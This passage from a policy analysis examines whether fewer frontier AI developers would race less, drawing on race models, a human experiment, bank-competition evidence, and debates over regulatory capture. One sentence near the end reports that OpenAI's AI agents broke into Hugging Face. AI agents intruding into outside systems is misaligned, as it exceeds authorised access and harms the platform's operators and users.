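or, if that is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. The number of teams affects only the cost. A team that will probably lose has little success of its own to put at risk, so in a larger field each team takes fewer precautions.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table shows the probability of disaster for two and five teams, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity at its maximum (e = 1).

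| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five always raises the risk when cutting safety helps a lot, but lowers it when skill dominates and each team knows only its own capability. In the second case, only weak teams cut safety, and the most capable team always wins. With two teams, a team cuts safety if its capability is below 2 out of 10, so the winner has cut safety only if both teams are below 2, which has a 4% chance. With five teams, the cut-off rises to 5, but the chance that all five are below it is 3%. The best of five weak teams also tends to be close to the cut-off, where it takes nearly full precautions.

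### Two close rivals or many distant ones

When every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Call this lead Δ. To win, the runner-up has to set its own safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ / e

at which the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting further. Two equal rivals have no lead between them, so they take no precautions and a disaster is certain. A leader that is 0.6 ahead of five followers chooses a safety level of 0.6 when e is 1, and the risk is 40%. Six teams can be safer than two.

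The number of teams matters here only because the leader is more likely to have a close rival when there are more teams. With μ = 1, the average lead over the second-placed team is 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five.

This complicates the argument that safety rules make companies race less by reducing their number. Compliance costs usually drive out the weakest company first. If the fourth-placed company closes, the distance between the first and second stays the same, and so does the leader's safety level. Only the runner-up's exit would make the leader more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and losing a start-up that can't raise the money for compliance would not change how close those two are.

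In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Emery, Park and Trager object to the assumption that the highest score always wins. In a real race, luck and the choice of research method also matter, so a tiny lead doesn't guarantee victory. They add a measure of *decisiveness*, which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are at least as dangerous under most of the conditions they examined, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

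In a two-player model, learning a rival's capability makes the race safer if the players are far apart, because they compete less, and more dangerous if they are close, because they cut precautions to win. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only in very decisive races, and that otherwise the reduction in risk when rivals are far apart outweighs the increase when they are close.

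They also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, the risk goes up, partly because players who are behind take fewer precautions and partly because each player relies on the other's precautions. A distant follower may be dangerous even if it puts no pressure on the leader. Its exit would then reduce the risk without making anyone else more careful.

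### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more at once. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

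The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that cautious people would choose Safe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe equally often at a maximum risk of 60% and 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a player's opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same rose by more than 80%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates are slightly in the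 opposite direction.

If people cut corners largely because their rivals do, a safety floor directly removes one of the main triggers by stopping every rival from cutting corners. The experiment can't measure the effect of shrinking the field, because every race had two players. Each player's risk also fell on that player alone, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm others too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, which follow more extreme strategies than people do, so it is a poor guide to how companies would behave.

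### Economic models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

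In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the field is below a critical size, but in a larger field they race even though AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development. In a field below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. A compliance cost could therefore backfire in a small field if the money went on paperwork, since firms would have less left for safety work that the law doesn't require. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious government project can reduce the risk even though it adds a competitor. How a new developer behaves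 can therefore matter more than its effect on the size of the field.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the most detailed estimates. It models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. More capability research shortens the period, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys every developer's value, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

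A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative danger by enough. With N developers, the necessary reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three developers it comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. A common rule for the whole industry, designed to maximise the developers' joint profit, would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

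| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing therefore adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when there are three developers. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed no longer helped to win it, the chance would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But if each developer first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

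These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% chance of catastrophe from racing comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that makes this their best strategy. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead, the contest's average share would fall from 65% to 44%. If it were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

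In the model, removing a developer reduces the chance of catastrophe more when the field is smaller, and this pattern is more useful than the exact numbers. Going from three developers to two reduces the chance by 22 percentage points, and going from four to three reduces it by six. Going from five to four changes nothing, because developers in both cases already spend everything they can on capability research. All the developers in the model are equally capable, so even the six-point reduction probably overstates the effect of losing a start-up that is well behind the leaders.

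Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that limiting the race to two firms doesn't guarantee that it will be calm. In their model, each firm can speed up or pause at any time and sees what the other does. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that ability. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology advances.

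*Pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety does. Two firms that pace together give up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β), so they can keep pacing only if the danger of racing is at least that high. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g) × α, so permanent racing can continue until the danger exceeds that amount. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing is possible when the danger is at least 0.5, and permanent racing when it is at most 1. At a danger of 0.9, the firms could do either, depending on how each expects the other to respond.

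Close rivals can restrain each other in this model because if one speeds up, the other sees it and speeds up too, so neither gains much. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so being close rivals only makes them less careful. Real companies can respond to each other, but only to changes they can see.

*Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that decide when to stop for good. If firms immediately see each other stop, none will go beyond a certain point, and the argument extends to any number of firms. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, two firms may race until disaster.

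The models differ on how the number of firms affects racing, partly because they hold different things constant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power, but the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may spend less on capability research as the field grows, although the total risk still rises from one developer to five. Most of the models support the claim that fewer firms race less, but not for every firm that a compliance cost might remove.

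### Separating the two effects

Let R(n, f) be the risk of disaster with n developers and safety floor f. Before the law there are n0 developers and the floor is f0, which may mean no floor at all. After it there are n1 developers and the floor is f1. The total change in risk is

[R(n0, f1) − R(n0, f0)] + [R(n1, f1) − R(n0, f1)]

The first bracket is the direct effect of changing the floor while the number of developers stays the same. The second is the field-shrinking effect, in which the number of developers changes under the new floor. R(n0, f1) is the case in which a government grant keeps every company in the race.

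The numbers in this example are invented. A law requires tests before release, and one of four developers closes because of the cost.

| Risk of disaster (invented) | Four developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 20% | 16% |
| Floor | 11% | 10% |

The risk falls by 10 points in total. The direct effect lowers it by nine points, from 20 to 11, and the field-shrinking effect lowers it by one more, from 11 to 10. The exit's effect is measured with the floor in force because the floor is what causes the company to leave. Comparing the two figures without a floor would instead credit the exit with four points.

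In the example, skipped tests account for 12 of the original 20 points of risk, and careless use of new models inside the companies accounts for the other eight. The law reduces the risk from skipped tests to three points, however many developers there are. It doesn't cover internal use. That risk falls from eight points to seven when one developer leaves.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the number of developers stops mattering for conduct that the law covers. With no information about capabilities and with e and μ both at 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and two teams choose 0.5. If a law requires at least 0.9, every team chooses exactly 0.9 because it would prefer a lower level, and the risk is 10% with either five teams or two. With five teams at the start, the law's direct effect is to lower the risk by 70 percentage points, and the field-shrinking effect is zero.

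Shrinking the field reduces risk more when the floor is weak. If the law requires only 0.4, the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 60%. If three of them then leave, the other two voluntarily choose 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. Poor enforcement has a similar result, because developers that can ignore the floor race as they would without one. Fines as small as those in California and New York might not stop developers from ignoring it.

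The second bracket can also include a fall in risk unrelated to racing. Suppose four developers all meet the floor and each still has an independent 3% chance of causing a disaster. If one of them closes, the total risk drops from 11.5% to 8.7%, even though the other three are no more careful than before.

### Speed and internal use

A minimum requirement for testing or safety work still lets developers race on speed. Gan calculated what would happen if every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%. With three developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. At the same level of safety research, a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4%.

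This safety requirement directly reduces the risk by about 21 points. Without the requirement, losing one of the three developers would reduce it by 22 points. The critics' argument is strongest here, because a minimum safety standard that doesn't limit speed can do no more to reduce the risk than losing a leading company would.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Nvidia, promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and also sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, if one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three had to slow down.

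If a law limits speed for every developer, the number of developers no longer affects how fast they go. The same happens if all developers publish their capability findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

Internal use of models is harder to regulate because rivals and officials may not know about it. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when firms see each other's models only after release. Suppose safety advances half as fast as firms can develop models, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If it races while its rival goes no faster than safety, it builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay makes such restraint impossible, even with only two firms. Requiring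 firms to show internal models to an outside evaluator, who reports on their capabilities, would shorten the delay. This could reduce racing without driving any firm out, provided that smaller developers could afford the evaluator.

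## Do firms sheltered from competition take fewer risks? Evidence from banks

Most models of AI races predict that developers would take more care if there were fewer of them. There are too few frontier developers, with too short a record of accidents, to test this prediction. Banking is the best available substitute. Thousands of banks have competed in separate local markets, some with many banks and some with only one, and governments record bank failures, which can result from taking too much risk. Economists have studied how competition affects bank failure for decades, but they still disagree.

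### A bank with something to lose

A bank needs a licence, or charter, to operate. Its *charter value* is the future profit it would lose if it failed, which gives it a reason to avoid risk. Competition reduces that profit, so it should make banks less careful.

Suppose a bank can make prudent loans, which earn 5 this year for certain, or gamble on loans that earn 15 with a probability of 80%. Otherwise, the gamble makes the bank fail and close. Its owners then lose all future profit, but limited liability means they don't have to repay depositors out of their own pockets.

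If the bank expects 100 in future profit, prudence is worth 105 to its owners and the gamble is worth 80% of 115, or 92, so it refuses the gamble. If it expects only 10, prudence is worth 15 and the gamble 20, so it accepts. The bank gambles whenever it expects less than 35 in future profit. If each failure costs depositors 50, the gamble is bad for society, because it earns 2 on average while prudence earns 5.

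In the entry model, this choice depends on the number of banks. If two banks would each earn 100 in future profit, three would earn 56 each, four 36 and five 25. With five banks, all would gamble. If one left, the remaining four would become prudent. A second exit would not reduce risk-taking further, because the remaining banks would already be prudent.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks took more risks once competition had eroded the profits that made their charters valuable and kept them careful. This would explain why major problems began only in the early 1980s, after about fifty years of deposit insurance that rewarded risk-taking by charging every bank the same rate however risky it was. Among 85 large banking firms between 1970 and 1986, Keeley found that those with more valuable charters held more capital and had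 a lower risk of default. This is only a correlation, however, and good management could produce both a valuable charter and a low risk of default.

A rule meant to make banks safer can also reduce their charter value. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) studies capital requirements, which force owners to put more of their own money into the bank. Owners have more reason to be prudent because they lose that money if a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, and the cost reduces future profit. In the example, a bank with 30 in future profit gambles. If its owners have to put in 10 of their own, they have 40 at stake and choose prudence. If raising the 10 also cuts future profit to 22, they have only 32 at stake and gamble again. The paper concludes that capital requirements can make banks prudent, but that adding a cap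 on the interest banks pay depositors would do so more efficiently, because the cap protects banks' profits.

AI compliance costs could have the same side effect. If a safety rule costs each of four firms 2 in future profit and none of them leaves, each has 34 left instead of 36 and takes any gamble of this kind that the rule doesn't forbid. If the rule drives one firm out, the other three have about 54 each and stay prudent.

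### Why sheltered banks might be riskier

The charter value argument assumes that the bank chooses how risky its loans are, but much of the risk depends on what borrowers do with the money. Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that weaker competition can therefore make loans riskier, because it lets banks charge more interest, which encourages borrowers to take bigger risks.

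Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 112 and a risky one that returns 118 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the firm 7 and the risky one leaves it 6.5 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 10%, the safe project leaves 2 and the risky one leaves 4 on average, so the firm chooses the risky project, and the bank that charged the higher rate faces an even chance of default.

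David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010. They pointed out that interest from borrowers who repay helps a bank cover its losses on those who don't. A bank with 100 equal loans and a profit margin of 6% can survive about five complete losses, but at a margin of 2% it can survive only one. When competition lowers interest rates, fewer borrowers default, but the bank can absorb fewer defaults. The relationship between competition and bank failure can therefore be U-shaped, with failure becoming less likely at first as banks are added to a concentrated market and more likely later. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2026) also show that low interest rates in the wider economy lead banks to take more risk in competitive markets and less in monopolistic ones.

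Boyd and De Nicolò's argument has no close equivalent in AI. A company that pays more for an AI model has no obvious reason to use it more dangerously, though high prices might send some customers to open-weight models with weaker safeguards. The charter value argument applies more generally, to any firm that would lose future profits in a disaster.

### Entry barriers in small towns

Economists can't easily measure the effect of competition by comparing markets that have many banks with markets that have few, because a town's growth attracts banks and also changes how they lend. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) avoid this problem in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, using evidence from the National Banking Era (1864–1913).

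National banks, which held federal charters, could operate only one office each, so competition was local. To open a bank in a town of up to 6,000 people, founders had to raise at least $50,000 in capital. The minimum was $100,000 in towns with more than 6,000 people and $200,000 in those with more than 50,000. About two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that it was an obstacle. In 1876 the federal official in charge of the system defended such rules partly by arguing that small new banks in large cities made the established ones less profitable.

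A town's legal population came from the latest census, so the cost of entry changed only when a new census came out. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, which doubled the minimum capital for any new national bank there. Banks that were already open did not have to raise more capital, so a change in their behaviour after the census probably came from the weaker threat of new competitors.

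Carlson and colleagues compared towns just above 6,000 people with towns just below. The two groups were similar in past growth, railway access and number of banks. The data cover about 2,400 established banks in 1,700 towns, and more than 95% of the towns had only one or two national banks. The table gives the range of the main estimates for the ten years after a census.

| Outcome | Towns just above 6,000, compared with those just below | Average for the whole sample |
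|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth in established banks' loans | 12 to 15 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Established banks' capital as a share of their loans | 10 to 12 percentage points higher | 59% |
| Established banks that failed | 7 to 9 percentage points lower | 4% |

The higher entry cost deterred new banks, and the established ones lent less, kept more capital for each dollar of loans and failed less often. They were also less likely to hold much property seized from borrowers, which suggests they had chosen safer borrowers. State-chartered banks, which had their own and often lower capital requirements, did not take the place of the banks that were deterred.

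Established banks cut back their lending even in towns where no new bank opened during the decade, and around the 1880 census the cutback began immediately. Carlson and colleagues think that banks had been lending heavily to deter possible competitors and lent less once entry became harder. If leading AI companies had been racing to keep newcomers away, a safety rule could likewise slow them down before it drives anyone out.

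The towns with safer banks also had less credit, and farm output per person in their counties was lower ten years later.

The study is unusually relevant to the field-shrinking effect because established banks were exempt from the new requirement, so it had no direct effect on them. An AI safety floor would also bind incumbents, and a comparison before and after the law would mix that direct effect with the field-shrinking effect.

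The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. The fall in failures is larger than the average failure rate, which is possible only if banks just below the cut-off failed unusually often. *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main results, including the one on failures. But the fall in lending was no longer statistically significant when the most extreme 1% of observations at each end were dropped. Most estimates for new banks also lost significance after controlling for local growth in manufacturing and farming, partly because the comparison then included far fewer towns close to the cut-off.

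### Modern banks

American banks now have deposit insurance and a central bank that can lend to them in a crisis, so the nineteenth-century result might no longer hold. Jiang, Levine and Lin tested this in a 2017 study that Carlson and colleagues summarise. The study uses the gradual lifting of limits on interstate banking. Banks in a state open to nearby banks faced a stronger threat of entry than those in a state open only to distant banks. Banks that faced a stronger threat took more risk.

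In contrast, Jayaratne and Strahan found in 1998 that the same reforms, which lifted the limits on branches, made the banking system safer overall. Both results could be right, because the reforms increased competition but also let banks open branches in many places, so they no longer depended on one local economy. Jiang and colleagues' use of distance helps to separate these two effects.

Across dozens of studies of modern banks, the average effect of competition on stability is close to zero. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2005) suggests that the evidence is mixed partly because most studies have a good measure of either risk or competition, but not both. The small-town study deserves more weight than an average study because it comes closer to an experiment. But it shows only that shelter from competition made banks more careful when no government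 would rescue them and their owners had a lot to lose. If a bank failed, its owners lost their investment and could also have to pay up to the book value of their shares out of their own property.

### Too big to fail

A government may rescue a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy, even after promising not to. Large modern banks may expect this, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

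In the earlier example, the bank with 100 in future profit refused the gamble because it had a 20% chance of losing everything. Suppose the government would rescue the bank seven times out of ten and leave its owners in place. The owners would then lose only 30 on average if the gamble failed. That is below the dividing line of 35, so the bank gambles, while a bank with 36 in future profit and no hope of rescue still refuses.

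Reducing the number of banks can therefore either lower or raise risk. The remaining banks have more profit to lose, but each is larger and harder for the government to let fail. If they expect a rescue, they can be more dangerous than a larger number of banks that don't.

A government can rescue a bank without protecting its owners. When the US government saved Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, in 1984, it protected depositors and other creditors, while shareholders lost nearly everything. But this kind of rescue also makes banks less cautious, because creditors who feel safe will lend to a risky bank at low interest rates.

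No government has promised to rescue a frontier AI developer. An expectation of rescue could still arise if hospitals, banks and armed forces came to depend on one or two companies' models. A government might then hesitate to shut down one of those companies after a serious accident, or to impose a penalty that would bankrupt it.

### What AI developers have to lose

Frontier developers seem to have large future profits to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic have trillion-dollar valuations despite recent losses, so investors evidently expect large profits later. Google also has an advertising business that a scandal could damage. The start-up with $1 billion has much less to lose, so by this argument it would take the most risks if no law stopped it.

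But an AI company's trillion-dollar valuation may partly reflect investors' hope that it will dominate the market. Such a company may lose the lead that made it valuable if it slows down for safety, whereas a bank protects its charter by making fewer risky loans.

A disaster is also less certain to cost the responsible AI company its profits. When a bank fails, everyone knows which bank it was and the authorities close it, but if criminals misuse an AI model, investigators may never learn which model they used. A traceable accident could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, but the maximum fines in California and New York are tiny compared with the profits at stake. A catastrophe, as in the race models, could ruin careful companies along with the careless one.

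Banks in small towns had no prize for being first, and such a prize can change how much risk a firm takes. Suppose four AI companies each have 36 in future profit. Skipping a safety test adds a 5% risk of a disaster that would wipe out a company's profit, an average loss of 1.8. It also raises the company's chance of winning an extra prize of 100 by ten percentage points, an average gain of 10, so the company skips the test. If one competitor leaves and the future profit of the other three rises to 56 each, the average loss rises to 2.8. This is still less than the average gain of 10, so all three still skip the test.

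The numbers are invented, but the charter value argument fails in AI whenever the gain from speed exceeds the expected loss by this much. In Gan's model, too, most of the danger from racing comes from the contest for a commercial prize. Banking therefore provides good evidence that less competition can make firms more careful, but it only weakly supports expecting the same of frontier AI developers.

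Regulators can also increase what a careless company stands to lose without removing its competitors. Suppose a safety law let them suspend access to a company's models for skipping a required test, much as the Commerce Department briefly did to Anthropic on other grounds, and a suspension cost the company 20. If regulators caught half of all violations, the expected penalty would be 10. Adding the risk of disaster would bring the average cost of skipping the test to 11.8 with four companies and 12.8 with three. Both exceed the gain of 10, so every company would run the test in either case.

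## Do leading AI companies seek safety rules to keep rivals out?

Legislators usually consult the leading AI companies on the details of safety laws, and critics accuse those companies, especially Anthropic, of using the opportunity to protect themselves from competition.

### From airlines to AI licences

The accusation goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and usually get it in a form that benefits them. A government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help firms fix prices. American airlines are a standard example. The federal board that regulated them didn't approve any new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

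Stigler's explanation depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 a year each, and three companies split the $500 million equally. No customer will spend a day fighting the rule to save $5, but each company gains about $167 million a year and can afford a large lobbying office. The firms the rule hurts most may not exist yet, in which case they have no lobbyists.

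AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the technology changes quickly, that companies know far more about it than regulators do, and that a few companies hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise how little they know turn to dominant companies for advice. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* concludes that leading companies often write the rules that later protect them.

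In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. Stigler would have expected a leading company to propose such a rule, although Altman added that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Other large companies disagreed. IBM's representative at the same hearing wanted rules on particular uses of AI, and Google soon told the Commerce Department that it preferred to rely on existing agencies.

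Two months later, Howard (2023) replied in detail to such proposals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that, as with a computer or a pen, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe without denying people direct access to it. In his view, the public would get a restricted service while a few companies kept the full model and used it to build the next one faster. A newcomer would need a licence before it could try to catch up, and the established companies would have a strong incentive to win over the licensing board.

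The first step of Howard's argument is the weakest, because a safety floor can reduce a risk without guaranteeing that it disappears. The step about licences is stronger, and it doesn't depend on compliance costs. Howard thought that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford the roughly $100 million it then cost to train a leading model. In his account, the need for permission keeps newcomers out, however much money they have.

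Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that endangered American start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his attack, in August 2026, on a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks attributed the plan to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called it a government approval agency in disguise, and predicted that models would queue for tests like drivers at a licensing office. A queue is a more plausible barrier than the price of a test, because a start-up can run out of money while it waits.

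Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for the whole industry to slow down drew similar accusations from the right and the left. A Townhall commentary said that Amodei, Altman and Musk all wanted every competitor to slow down with them, and that their companies could survive complicated rules better than anyone else. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic.

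Amodei went further in a later essay, proposing mandatory risk assessments, government-mandated tests and powers for regulators to stop a company from developing a new model or using it internally, according to The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026). The conservative critics would mostly prefer fewer rules, while Karpf would prefer tougher ones that the industry had no part in shaping. He cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

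### What the argument predicts

If leading companies want safety rules to keep rivals out, they should favour rules with high fixed costs, such as audits, over rules whose cost grows with sales. They should want wide coverage and oppose exemptions for small firms. They should also try to base the rules on what they already do, so that most of the extra cost falls on others. The rules would also have to be expensive, because a company that lobbies for a cheap rule pays for it without keeping anyone out.

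A company's support for rules that also cover its rivals is weaker evidence than it seems that it wants to keep them out, because a company that honestly fears a race would want its rivals to slow down too. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without the government, since the two of them, he argued, set the pace. But he also complained, in the post that Townhall reproduces, that they wanted evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. The second complaint is a better test of whether they want to keep rivals out, since there is little safety reason to impose the same burden on a company that can't build a dangerous model.

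### Company positions on the bills

The first big test was California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and California and New York passed milder laws the next year.

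| Bill | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Asked for major changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticised an early version, then supported the final one | Supported the final version |

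Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it even though his own company develops frontier models. These positions are hard to explain with the moat argument. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay the fixed cost of an annual audit, yet three of the largest developers fought the bill. Defenders of the argument can reply that SB 1047 was a poor moat because it exempted cheaper models and exposed developers to lawsuits. That may be right, but it would make the moat argument consistent with companies either supporting or opposing a bill.

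Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others urged the EU to put the duties on companies that build products with general-purpose AI, and to spare the companies that make the models. This lobbying was self-interested and could have burdened many small firms. But it would have reduced the cost of becoming a model developer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these companies wanted safety rules to keep rivals out.

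Anthropic fits the argument better because it has supported more rules than its competitors, but its record is also mixed. Townhall finds it suspicious that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and didn't mention product liability, a cost that grows as a company's products do more. But in 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely less on enforcing rules before any harm occurs and more on holding developers responsible after a catastrophe. During the debate on the RAISE Act, its co-founder Jack Clark warned that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. The sponsors answered that the bill didn't cover small companies, so the warning may have been a convenient argument against a bill that Anthropic disliked for other reasons.

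Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers is the clearest evidence against the charge that it seeks safety rules to keep rivals out. The main duties of SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In his reply to Sacks in October 2025, Amodei cited this exemption as a reason for supporting the law, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want many start-ups to build apps on its models and still want none to train rival frontier models.

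As predicted, companies do base rules on their own practices. Anthropic said that SB 53 would require what it and other frontier developers already did, and Karpf makes the same observation about the proposals of 2026. But a law that requires existing practice still stops companies from abandoning it. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) notes that Anthropic has revised earlier safety commitments. He is accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy, but the revisions are also a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments.

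The paperwork that SB 53 requires costs far too little to keep out anyone who could otherwise reach the frontier. Amodei's later proposals would be a much stronger barrier to entry. If regulators could refuse to let a newcomer develop its model, the risk of refusal alone could deter its investors. His support for a cheap law in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether the more demanding rules he now proposes would exclude anyone.

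OpenAI's position has changed the most. It called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, two years after opposing California's bill. A single national law could raise costs, but if it replaced differing state laws, it would reduce legal work, which would help small developers most. OpenAI may also have supported regulation to regain trust or head off worse rules after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July.

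### Money on both sides

Leading AI companies and their executives have funded opposing sides of the campaign over AI regulation. If safety rules protected all of these companies, one would expect them to fund the same side. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

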